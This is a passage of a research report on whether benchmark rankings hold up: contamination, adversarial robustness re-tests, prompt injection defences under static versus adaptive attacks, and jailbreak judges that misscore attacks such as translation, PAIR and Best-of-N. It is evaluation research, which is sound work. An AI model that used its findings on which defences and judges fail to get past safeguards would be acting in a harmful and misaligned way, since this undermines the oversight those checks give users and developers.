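Language models often fail the condition of independence. Developers train them on huge, often undisclosed collections of text, and some collections contain far more material resembling a given test than others. Sculley and colleagues found detailed knowledge of Kaggle's standard test datasets in every major language model they tried. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that such differences in training data can explain why one family of models appears better than another. They propose training every model on the same relevant data before testing it.

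In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training each model on the benchmark's own training examples, which are separate from its test questions. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares models two at a time. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If we ignore ties, a typical pair of benchmarks put about three quarters of model pairs in the same order before the extra training and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

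Before the extra training, even benchmarks for the same skill often ranked models differently. The average tau between the two mathematics benchmarks was 0.55 before the training and 0.84 after it.

The extra training might have created this agreement artificially. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by how well they predicted new text before the extra training. Among models not already trained to follow instructions, this ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (a tau of 0.78), which suggests that the extra training had revealed a real difference in quality. Among models already trained to follow instructions, tau was only 0.51.

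The procedure also changes what is measured, from a model's performance as it stands to what it can achieve after adaptation. Zhang and colleagues still recommend testing a model directly if it is about to go into use. A user who will not adapt the model gains nothing from its potential. Some commercial providers also don't readily allow outsiders to train their models.

Wang and Heckel's *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (March 2026) introduces a version that needs almost no training data. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer. It then works through the benchmark's questions without the answers, and earns a reward when a response matches the majority of its own responses. This made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much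 more similar. Because the model practises on the test questions, Wang and Heckel also tested it after practice on only half of them, and its accuracy on the other half was almost the same.

They then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with versions that other teams had trained further to reason better. In the published results, these versions led the original by 27 points on average. After all the models had received the same preparation, the gap nearly disappeared, and the original beat several of the further-trained versions. Versions trained on the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept a lead. The further-trained versions did perform better as released, but most of the 27-point gap was poor evidence that they reasoned better.

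Equal preparation has a weakness, because somebody has to choose the training data and that choice can affect the scores. Wang and Heckel trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. Their own method uses a single practice question, and the choice of question changed the result by less than a point.

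### When one arm has trained on the test

The extreme case of unequal preparation is contamination, in which a model trains on the test questions. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained several models on half the questions from six reasoning benchmarks, along with worked solutions.

| Average over six benchmarks | Before | After contamination | Gain |
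|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 9.4 |

Before contamination, the Llama model scored lower than the smaller Qwen model on all six benchmarks. After contamination, it beat the clean version of that model on all six. It also beat the clean version of the much larger Qwen model on three of the six and, narrowly, on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned methods of reasoning as well as particular answers, so some of the gain may be real.

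Training every model on the test wouldn't restore the original order either, because the gains ranged from 2.7 to 11.8 points. The Llama model would still have overtaken the smaller Qwen model.

### When the attack chooses the test

An adversarial test breaks the condition of independence by design. An attack that adapts to a defence searches for inputs on which that defence fails, so each defence faces a different test. Recht and colleagues draw a similar contrast with their own experiment, noting that adversarial changes to an image have to be finely tuned and that models withstand random changes much better. The extra difficulty therefore comes from the search, which may work well against one defence and badly against another.

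In the skill model, a ranking can reverse when the attack works better against one classifier than the other. Suppose the attack finds inputs with a mean difficulty of 0.75 against the classifier with a skill of 1, but gets stuck against the classifier with a skill of 0.5 and leaves the mean at 0. With σ = 1 in both cases, the better classifier scores 57% and the worse one 64%. When σ is fixed, accuracy in this model depends only on skill minus mean difficulty, so a high score can come from either a good defence or a poor search.

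Robust accuracy depends on the most damaging change the threat model allows for each classifier, so a fair comparison can use different inputs for each defence. The comparison becomes unreliable when the searches get closer to that worst case for some defences than for others. Researchers could avoid this by testing every defence against the same fixed list of attacks, which would make the test more like ImageNet. But developers can prepare a defence for a known list, much as they can train a language model on a known benchmark, and the resulting ranking would cover only the attacks on the list. To find out whether it also holds against an attacker who adapts, researchers need to attack the same defences again with stronger methods.

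## Do rankings of defences survive a stronger attack?

Researchers have re-tested many published defences with stronger attacks, and this has often changed their ranking as well as their scores. Defences that work in similar ways mostly keep their order. The defences that fall furthest tend to be those that blocked the original attack without removing the weakness it targeted.

### Twenty-five defences tested twice

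By 2020, most papers on defended image classifiers tested them with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack changes an image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and keeps the total change within the threat model's limit. The researcher has to choose the step size and the measure of error, and a bad choice makes the attack weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed these choices by building AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks:

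- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error
- the same version of PGD with a new measure of error, the difference of logits ratio (DLR)
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's label
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the classifier's output scores

AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. AutoAttack is not an adaptive attack, because nobody adjusts it to the defence, and Croce and Hein propose it only as a minimum test.

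They ran it on 25 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, letting it change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The published robust accuracy was too high for 24 of them. The table shows nine of the 25, named after their authors.

| Defence | Published | Re-tested | Published rank | Re-tested rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 36.5% | 1 | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang, model B | 66.9% | 26.9% | 2 | 22 |
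| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 59.5% | 3 | 1 |
| Wang and Zhang, model A | 58.6% | 29.4% | 5 | 21 |
| Rice and colleagues | 58.0% | 53.4% | 6 | 4 |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 56.3% | 56.0% | 9 | 2 |
| Qin and colleagues | 52.8% | 52.8% | 13 | 5 |
| Madry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.0% | 17 | 10 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 0.0% | 24 | 25 |

The defences with the two highest published scores fell to 17th and 22nd place under AutoAttack. Zhang and Xu's published score was 6 points higher than Carmon's, but under AutoAttack their defence scored 23 points lower, because their published score was inflated by 32 points and Carmon's by only 3.

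Croce and Hein did not calculate how well the published and re-tested orders agree, so the correlations here are this report's calculations from their table. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation is about 0.38 for all 25 defences and about 0.96 for the 16 whose scores were inflated by less than 6 points.

The 25 defences form 300 pairs, and the published scores rank 96 of them differently from AutoAttack. Only 9 of these 96 are among the 120 pairs within the group of 16. Another 76 are among the 144 pairs that compare a defence from that group with one of the nine whose scores were badly inflated, so the published scores ranked those pairs slightly worse than chance.

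This split illustrates the rule that unequal inflation changes the order, but it doesn't test it, because the defences were grouped by the inflation found in the re-test. Among the 16, inflation ranged from about zero to 5.7 points, so it could not have reversed the order of any two defences whose re-tested scores were more than about 5.8 points apart. The re-tested scores in this group span nearly 26 points, which made a high correlation almost certain. To test the rule, researchers would have to predict which defences had badly inflated scores before attacking them again.

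Some of the disagreement arose because teams had not tested their own defences equally hard. Qin's team had attacked its defence with PGD from 180 different starting points, and its published score was the only one that AutoAttack did not lower. Two defences with slightly higher published scores, about 53%, dropped to 49% under AutoAttack. Qin's defence had ranked below them in the published results because it had been tested more carefully.

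### Gradient masking

The gradient measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Gradient masking occurs when a defended classifier has no useful gradient for an attack to follow. The damaging changes to the image still exist, but an attack that relies on the gradient can't find them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. They describe three causes:

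- operations that have no gradient, or numerical errors that give a wrong one
- randomness in the defence, which makes a gradient from a single run misleading
- very long chains of computation, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes uselessly large

New attacks that worked around these problems broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The other two defences used adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples. Neither showed any sign of masking, and the better one kept a robust accuracy of 47%.

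Masking can be accidental. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a score of 3 and the only alternative a score of 1. The standard conversion to probabilities gives the correct label 88%. If we multiply all the classifier's scores by 100, it makes the same decision on every image, but the correct label's probability now rounds to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy then rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it makes no progress. The two classifiers are equally robust, but the second would appear much more robust under the same attack.

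Croce and Hein found this in a real defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Its robust accuracy was 79.7% under the cross-entropy version of PGD, barely below its 81.3% accuracy on unaltered images, but only 40.2% under the full ensemble. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant made the gradient-based attack's result much more accurate.

This is why inflation differs so much between families of defences. It also suggests that the teams' use of different attacks was not the only reason the published ranking failed. Croce and Hein give separate results for each part of AutoAttack, so we can see how the defences would have ranked if every team had used the same part. The table shows how well the ranking from each part agrees with the ranking from the full ensemble.

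| Basis of the ranking | All 25 defences | The 16 with little inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Square Attack | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| FAB | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| PGD with DLR | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Testing every defence with the cross-entropy attack would have produced a worse ranking than the published scores did. That attack ranks Pang's defence first with 89.5%, although two of the other attacks reduce its score to 0%. FAB's ranking is badly wrong for only one defence, which it places second with 58.1% although its re-tested score is 0.3%. These correlations are, if anything, too high, because each attack is part of the ensemble that supplies the reference ranking.

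PGD with DLR did well here, but it can fail too. Against a defence by Xiao and colleagues, tested at almost the same perturbation size, it left 32.3% of images correctly classified, while Square Attack left 20.4%. An attack that doesn't use the gradient should not do better than one that does, and Athalye and colleagues list such a result among the warning signs of masking. Other signs are a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, and an attack that fails on some images even with no limit on the perturbation size.

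Croce and colleagues attacked Xiao's defence again for their RobustBench leaderboard. The full ensemble had measured its robust accuracy at 18.5%, but running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered this to 7.4%. AutoAttack now gives a warning when Square Attack succeeds on noticeably more images than the gradient-based attacks. The leaderboard also excludes three kinds of defence on which standard attacks are unreliable: those with zero gradients, those that use randomness, and those that run an optimisation procedure on every input. These restrictions make it more likely that the entries' scores are inflated by similar amounts, but the ranking cannot show whether an excluded defence is better than the listed ones.

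### Defences that weakened the model

The third excluded group includes adaptive test-time defences, which try to clean up each image, or adjust the model to it, before classifying it. Here "adaptive" describes the defence, not the attack. Developers usually add such a defence to an existing classifier, so the natural comparison is between that classifier with and without the defence.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10. The reported robust accuracy was too high for all nine, and four of them made the underlying classifier less robust.

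| Defence | Published, with defence | Re-tested, with defence | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Kang and colleagues | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

Three of these losses are 2 points or less, so it is safer to say that these defences gave no benefit than that they did harm. Wu's defence, for example, lowered robust accuracy on one of three underlying classifiers and made almost no difference on the other two. The 5.5-point loss for Hwang's defence is stronger evidence of harm, especially as a loss of 5.1 points appeared on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes.

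The original comparisons were wrong because the defended and undefended classifiers faced attacks of different quality. Researchers usually used a transfer attack, in which they alter images to fool the classifier alone and then show the same images to the classifier with its defence. The attack is therefore designed only against the undefended classifier. Under a transfer attack, Hwang's defence appeared to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.3% to 56.0%. An attack on the complete system lowered the defended classifier's accuracy to 43.8%.

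Some transfer attacks were even weaker because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image when it fails to fool the classifier. Kang's and Mao's underlying classifiers were already fairly robust, so most of the images in their transfer tests were unaltered. When Kang's defence was re-tested, the researchers instead transferred altered images that had fooled the underlying classifier or come close. The defence had seemed to add 7 points of robust accuracy with AutoAttack's images, but it subtracted almost 2 with the new ones.

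A defence by Alfarra and colleagues makes a classifier more confident in whatever label it already favours. This leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, apart from rare numerical errors, so the defence cannot add real robustness. Alfarra and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 79.2%, but under an attack that used only the predicted labels, robust accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

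The other four defences did make their classifiers more robust, as their developers had reported, but by much less than they had claimed. The largest gain came from a defence by Yoon and colleagues, which raised robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, compared with a published score of 69.7%. All the underlying classifiers had very low robust accuracy, which left a lot of room for improvement.

### Static and adaptive tests of language models

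Defences for language models can have a similar weakness that doesn't involve gradients. A filter that has learned to recognise known attack texts will do well on a list of those texts but may miss the same request in different words. A defence that doesn't rely on recognising attacks gets no such advantage from the list.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven existing prompt injection defences against static and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, a hijacking benchmark built on simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The static attacks use five sets of fixed texts. The adaptive attacks use six methods that observe how the defended agent behaves and revise the injected text in response. The comparison uses the highest attack success rate (ASR) against each defence for each type of attack. On Qwen3-4B,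 a small open model, the average over the seven defences rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

He and colleagues discuss the rise in ASR but not the change in the ranking of the defences, though their detailed results show both. The table gives the highest ASR for each defence, so lower is better.

| Defence | How it works | Qwen, static | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, static | Llama, adaptive |
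|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model | 4.5% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 20.0% |
| PIGuard | filters incoming text | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 35.0% |
| MELON | runs a hidden check | 6.0% | 30.0% | 6.4% | 32.5% |
| Sandwiching | repeats the user's task | 25.5% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PromptGuard | filters incoming text | 31.2% | 57.5% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| DataSentinel | runs a hidden check | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
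| Spotlighting | marks untrusted text | 45.7% | 52.5% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| No defence | | 46.2% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 35.0% |

The order changed on both models. On Llama, PIGuard went from the best of the seven to the worst, and was no better than having no defence. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, went from fourth to first. The rank correlation between the static and adaptive orders, again calculated from the published figures, is about 0.68 on Qwen and −0.45 on Llama. Ranking the defences by their average ASR instead of their highest gives correlations close to zero on both models (0.11 and −0.07). MetaSecAlign stayed near the top throughout, so a developer who had picked it from the static results would have chosen reasonably well.

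These correlations are imprecise because they come from only seven defences. The static and adaptive tests also used different sets of cases. The static tests covered 420, but the adaptive attacks were so expensive that the researchers ran them on only 40, which they selected because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. This selection makes the adaptive levels higher than they would be on the full set and could explain part of the change in order. The paper doesn't report static results on the same 40 cases, which would separate the effect of the selection from that of the stronger attack.

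Each score in the adaptive columns comes from 40 cases, so one case changes it by 2.5 points and many of the smaller differences mean little. PIGuard's fall is too large to dismiss for that reason. On Qwen, the most effective adaptive attack succeeded in 20 cases against PIGuard and 11 against Sandwiching, whereas in the static tests PIGuard's highest ASR was less than a quarter of Sandwiching's.

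In a larger re-test of 12 language model defences, Nasr and colleagues show how common such inflation is. Their results cannot be used to rank the defences, however, because they followed each defence's own test procedure. They warn that the resulting numbers are "not necessarily comparable across defenses".

### Rankings at a single perturbation size

A ranking can also change when every score is accurate. Most leaderboards for image classifiers allow one fixed amount of change to each image, but a defence that does best against small changes may not do best against larger ones. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack to rank 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet at ten perturbation sizes. When they limited the total change to an image, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places across the range of sizes. When they limited the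 change to each pixel value, all 10 ImageNet defences moved by at least two places.

Changing the permitted perturbation size changes the threat model and therefore the quantity being estimated, so two different rankings can both be correct. The same applies to changing the kind of limit. The defence that ranked first on CIFAR-10 under a limit on each pixel value ranked in the bottom half under the three other kinds of limit in the study.

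Scionis and colleagues propose a ranking that doesn't depend on a single size. For each image, they look for the smallest change that makes the classifier fail. From these results they draw a curve that shows what share of images the classifier still gets right as the permitted change grows. They then imagine an ideal defence that does as well on each image as the best real defence in the group. The Defense Optimality Index compares the two:

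index = area under the defence's curve / area under the ideal defence's curve.

The index can reverse a comparison made at the usual attack size. At the standard limit on total change, a CIFAR-10 defence by Wang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 58.9% for one by Maini and colleagues. But Maini's defence did better against larger changes and scored slightly higher on the index, with 60.4 out of 100 compared with 59.5.

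The index averages over all sizes of change instead of using just one. The area under a defence's curve equals the average size of the smallest successful change, counting images that the classifier already gets wrong as zero. Because the index ranks defences by that average, good performance against very large changes can make up for poor performance against small ones. Scionis and colleagues advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters to them. For example, a bank that worries only about barely visible changes would learn more from the left-hand end of the curve than from the index.

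Users still have to choose the kind of limit, and the results still depend on the attacks. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, and acknowledge that these attacks would misjudge defences that mask gradients. Their rankings barely changed when they raised the number of queries per image from 4,000 to 12,000. This suggests that 4,000 queries were enough for these attacks, but more queries of the same kind would not reveal masked gradients.

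### Comparisons within one family

Most researchers want to know whether a new version of their defence is better than the old one, rather than how every known defence ranks, so they test both versions with the same attack. If the versions fail in the same way, the attack should miss a similar share of weaknesses in each, and even a weak attack may rank them correctly.

AutoAttack's results offer some support for this. On the 16 defences whose published scores were little inflated, Square Attack's scores were 7 to 14 points too high, but its ranking still had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the full ensemble's. Croce and Hein observe that the most robust defences in their study were all variations on adversarial training. Among the 16, Square Attack misplaced the defence by Ding and colleagues the most. That defence seeks a level of robustness suited to each image, while most of the others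 aim at one fixed perturbation size.

Several papers in the same study tested more than one version of a defence. Two models by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had published scores of 41.4% and 36.3%. The re-test gave 38.5% and 33.7%, so the order stayed the same and the gap barely changed. Three versions of a defence by Grathwohl and colleagues fell from 47.6%, 41.8% and 19.8% to 9.9%, 8.2% and 6.4%. Their order also stayed the same, but the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 28 points to less than 4. Even that gap may be too large, because Croce and Hein made the altered images for the weakest version and reused them on the other two.

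Wang and Zhang's two models, which came from the same paper, are a counterexample. The one that had led by 8 points was 2 points worse under a stronger attack. Both scores had been inflated by around 30 points or more, and the amounts differed enough to reverse the order.

The language model results are similarly mixed. Sandwiching and Spotlighting both change how the agent's prompt presents the task or the untrusted text, and Sandwiching did better in the static and adaptive tests on both models, by similar margins each time. The two filters kept their order on Qwen but not on Llama, and so did the two defences that run hidden checks. Comparisons within a family are therefore more reliable, but their reliability depends on whether the attack fails against both defences for the same reasons and equally often. Researchers can look for evidence of this by checking each defence for signs of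 masking and by repeating the comparison with a different kind of attack.

Some comparisons need less testing because a stronger attack can only lower a classifier's robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues give the example of replacing a defence by Gowal and colleagues with Maini's. When each pixel value could change by at most 8 steps, Maini's defence had a robust accuracy of 36.0% after 4,000 queries per image, while Gowal's still had 66.7% after 12,000. Further attacks on Maini's defence could only widen the gap, so a developer can reject it after 4,000 queries per image, unless there is reason to think a new attack would break Gowal's.

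If the candidate had scored higher after 4,000 queries, the developer could not have accepted it on that score alone, because the remaining queries might have lowered the score. Papers that introduce a defence nearly always claim that it beats an older one, so the new defence needs the strongest attack. Its developers know best how to design that attack, but they also have the most to lose if it succeeds.

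## What if the judge errs more for one arm than for another?

The results of language model experiments depend on the judge as well as on the strength of the attack. An appendix to a red-teaming paper from October 2026 gives the usual defence of a shared judge, which has two conditions. The first is that all methods used the same judge with the same settings, "ensuring systematic biases affect all methods equally". The second is that the judge's error is much smaller than the gaps between the methods.

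The second condition should compare each gap with twice the margin of error of a score, because errors in both scores affect the gap. The paper puts that margin at 2.5 percentage points and treats its smallest gap, 3.4 points, as safe because it is larger. But if the judge's errors raise the higher score by 2.5 points and lower the other by 2.5, the gap is 5 points too large and the reported order is wrong. The gap is safe if both errors are the same, but that is the first condition.

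The margin is also too small. The appendix takes the judge's false positive rate (FPR) as 0.12 and its true positive rate (TPR) as 0.85. It corrects a score of 70.6% to about 70%, but the formula gives (0.706 − 0.12) / (0.85 − 0.12) = 0.80, so at those error rates the uncorrected score was about 10 points too low.

The paper's human labels also don't show that the judge treated every method alike. They include 122 real violations, and the judge caught 104 of them, so even with all the labels pooled, the TPR is uncertain by about plus or minus 6 points. If two methods truly succeeded 80% of the time, a difference of just over 4 points in TPR would produce the whole 3.4-point gap. The appendix does note that error rates may vary between kinds of harm and between target models.

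### Eight attacks under three judges

The two success rates for translation attacks given earlier, 96.0% and 2.7%, come from a larger test. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. They then scored the results with three judges:

- keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success
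- a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses
- a rubric judge, in which the language model Qwen3-30B checks for a refusal and rates how specific and convincing the response is

The table shows each attack's average success rate over the three models, or 150 cases.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
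| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| ICA | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation ranked first under two judges and last under the third. The rubric judge's rank correlation, calculated from these averages, is −0.46 with keyword matching and −0.55 with the classifier, while keyword matching and the classifier agree fairly well (0.77). Eight attacks are too few for precise correlations, but the judges clearly differ by more than a uniform shift in scores. No judge was the strictest on every attack. The classifier scored translation far higher than the rubric judge did, but gave DeepInception zero.

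Every column of the table meets the "same judge" condition. If all three judges are meant to measure the same quantity, at least one must have favoured some attacks over others. Keyword matching clearly did, because it passes responses that only translate the request back into English (31 of the 50 Vicuna responses that Nguyen and colleagues read). Translation produces far more of these than an attack in plain English would.

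The rubric judge's order may be wrong. Nobody had checked this judge against independent human labels, apart from an informal review in a separate experiment that found a success rate of about 42%, compared with the judge's 50%. The judge model, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasive prompts for PAP, which it ranked first. It guided PAIR too, which it ranked only sixth, so sharing a model with the judge doesn't guarantee a high score. The attacks also had different attempt budgets, so none of the three columns ranks them fairly.

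A judge that treats every response the same way can still err more for one arm than for another if the arms get different numbers of responses per request. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed responses. If an attack gets one response per request, the judge wrongly counts 1% of the failed requests as successes. If the attack gets 50, and the errors are independent, the judge wrongly counts about 39.5% of them (1 − 0.99^50).

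The order of the three models was more stable than the order of the attacks. All three judges rated Vicuna the most vulnerable on average, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2. Each model's average covers the same eight attacks, so a judge that overrates translation raises all three averages. The order of the models was less stable under individual attacks. Under PAIR, the classifier rated Llama 2 the most vulnerable, at 60%, while the other two judges rated it the least vulnerable.

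### Why some judges favour particular attacks

Souly and colleagues suggest that this kind of bias arises because many jailbreaks that stop a model refusing also make its answers worse. They tested this by running 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to answer harmful requests. Dolphin answers such requests without a jailbreak, so any difference in quality between jailbreaks should reflect their effect on its abilities. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin.

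They found the same pattern with harmless questions. GPT-4o answered 171 multiple-choice questions from the general knowledge test MMLU, rewritten in the style of each jailbreak. It tended to score lower under the jailbreaks that were better at preventing refusals.

A judge that looks mainly for refusals will therefore overrate the attacks that degrade the answers most. Its false positive rate rises with the degradation, which differs between attacks, so the error can't cancel out when a researcher compares them.

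### An audit with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, compares judges with people on the outputs of real attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) covers 100 requests from the HarmBench benchmark and four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, and Qwen-3-32B. Its five attack conditions are:

- direct requests, repeated without alteration
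- GCG, which searches for text to add to the request
- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide the search
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps revising the request
- Best-of-N, which tries many random variations and keeps the response that a judge finds most harmful

The researchers tested the judges Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. People rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. They labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid outside workers to label 4,272. They checked 90 of the workers' labels and agreed with 95% of the decisions on whether a response was harmful.

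The paper has two mistakes in its figures for these labels. It gives the total as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another, but the two batches add up to 6,642. It also gives the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts imply that only about 22% were harmful, which fits the paper's remark that low ratings were more common than high ones.

That percentage matters because people labelled only responses that another automated judge, the fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. According to their labels, nearly four in five of these flags were wrong.

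To test the other judges, the researchers drew a balanced set of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for every pairing of attack and model, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The four judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption.

Accuracy also varied with the attack and the model. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama's responses to direct requests and 58% of the larger Gemma's. On Llama's responses, JailJudge's chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG, where guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over the judges, responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

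The errors changed the ranking of the attacks. In the paper's main illustration, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before correction and the lowest after it. The correction multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. Best-of-N tried each request up to 10,000 times and selected the responses that a judge scored highest, which gave it many chances to benefit from the judge's mistakes.

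How the researchers chose responses for labelling makes the judges look less accurate than they would in ordinary use. One automated judge had already misclassified every harmless response in the sample as harmful, so other judges were more likely than usual to make the same mistake. Mu tested the same HarmBench classifier on a human-labelled set that included ordinary refusals, and it was 88.3% accurate.

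The audit also doesn't measure how many successes StrongREJECT missed, because the researchers didn't label the responses it had not counted as successes. If StrongREJECT missed more real successes under one attack than under another, the corrected ranking could also be wrong. The researchers left these responses out because most were obvious failures, and labelling them would have used up the budget.

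### Does the error follow the attack or the model?

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a language model and reports a success rate for each. About four fifths of its built-in judges use fixed rules, such as searching for particular words. The researchers collected about 23,000 responses from three models across 25 attack categories and compared Garak's default judges with a language model, Grok-4.1.

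The default judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in one category to 97% in another. To find out which judge was right, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge the responses in those 22 categories by a more detailed procedure. On average, the default judges agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time. But the default judges' agreement ranged from 2% to 100% depending on the category, and in four categories they agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok did.

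Ranking attack categories by Garak's default scores is therefore unreliable. Using the same judge for every category wouldn't solve the problem, because Grok's accuracy also varied by category, from about 60% to 100%. Agreement with GPT-5.2 was slightly higher when Grok replaced the default judge in 17 categories (89.9%) than when it did so in every category (89.3%). Using different judges for different attacks can thus make a comparison more accurate, provided the judges apply the same standard of success.

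Erez and colleagues conclude that judge error depends mainly on the type of attack and much less on the model. If so, comparing models under one attack is safer than comparing attacks. That fits the stable order of models in the eight-attack study. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measured uncertainty with a single agreement rate per attack, so the similarity between models may partly come from the calculation. In the human audit, the effect of the attack depended on the model.

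GPT-5.2 is also an imperfect reference. It agreed with the first author's labels on 93% of 200 responses, but 10 of its 14 errors fell in three categories. Each category had an average of eight labels, which is too few to measure GPT-5.2's accuracy within any one category.

Judges can also favour particular models. *CyclicJudge* (2026) had five language models judge the answers of unattacked models on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen tied for first place when it judged its own answers, but came last by consensus. The judges agreed more on a second benchmark, MindEval, where four of the five produced the same ranking.

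### Judges that ranked attacks as people did

Some automated judges have ranked attacks well. In 2024, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks, and compared the median ratings with those of nine automated judges, seven of which are in the table. Average error ranges from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation compares each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the human ranking.

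| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.02 | 0.90 |

In this table, the three judges that ranked the jailbreaks well had almost no average error, and every judge with a large average error ranked them badly. If inflation usually affected all attacks alike, some judges should have had both a large average error and a good ranking. The evidence covers only 17 jailbreaks and one model, and it comes from the team that built StrongREJECT, but it suggests that when a judge's scores are far off on average, we should not assume that it ranks attacks correctly.

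The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge is the best in this table, but most of its flags were wrong in the later audit. Both results can be true, because precision depends on how rare real successes are. Suppose an attack makes 10,000 attempts, of which 100 truly succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.03. It flags 90 real successes and 297 failures. It therefore classifies 97% of the responses correctly, but only 23% of its flags are correct. A judge that works well on a mixture of responses may be unreliable for an attack that makes thousands of attempts and rarely succeeds.

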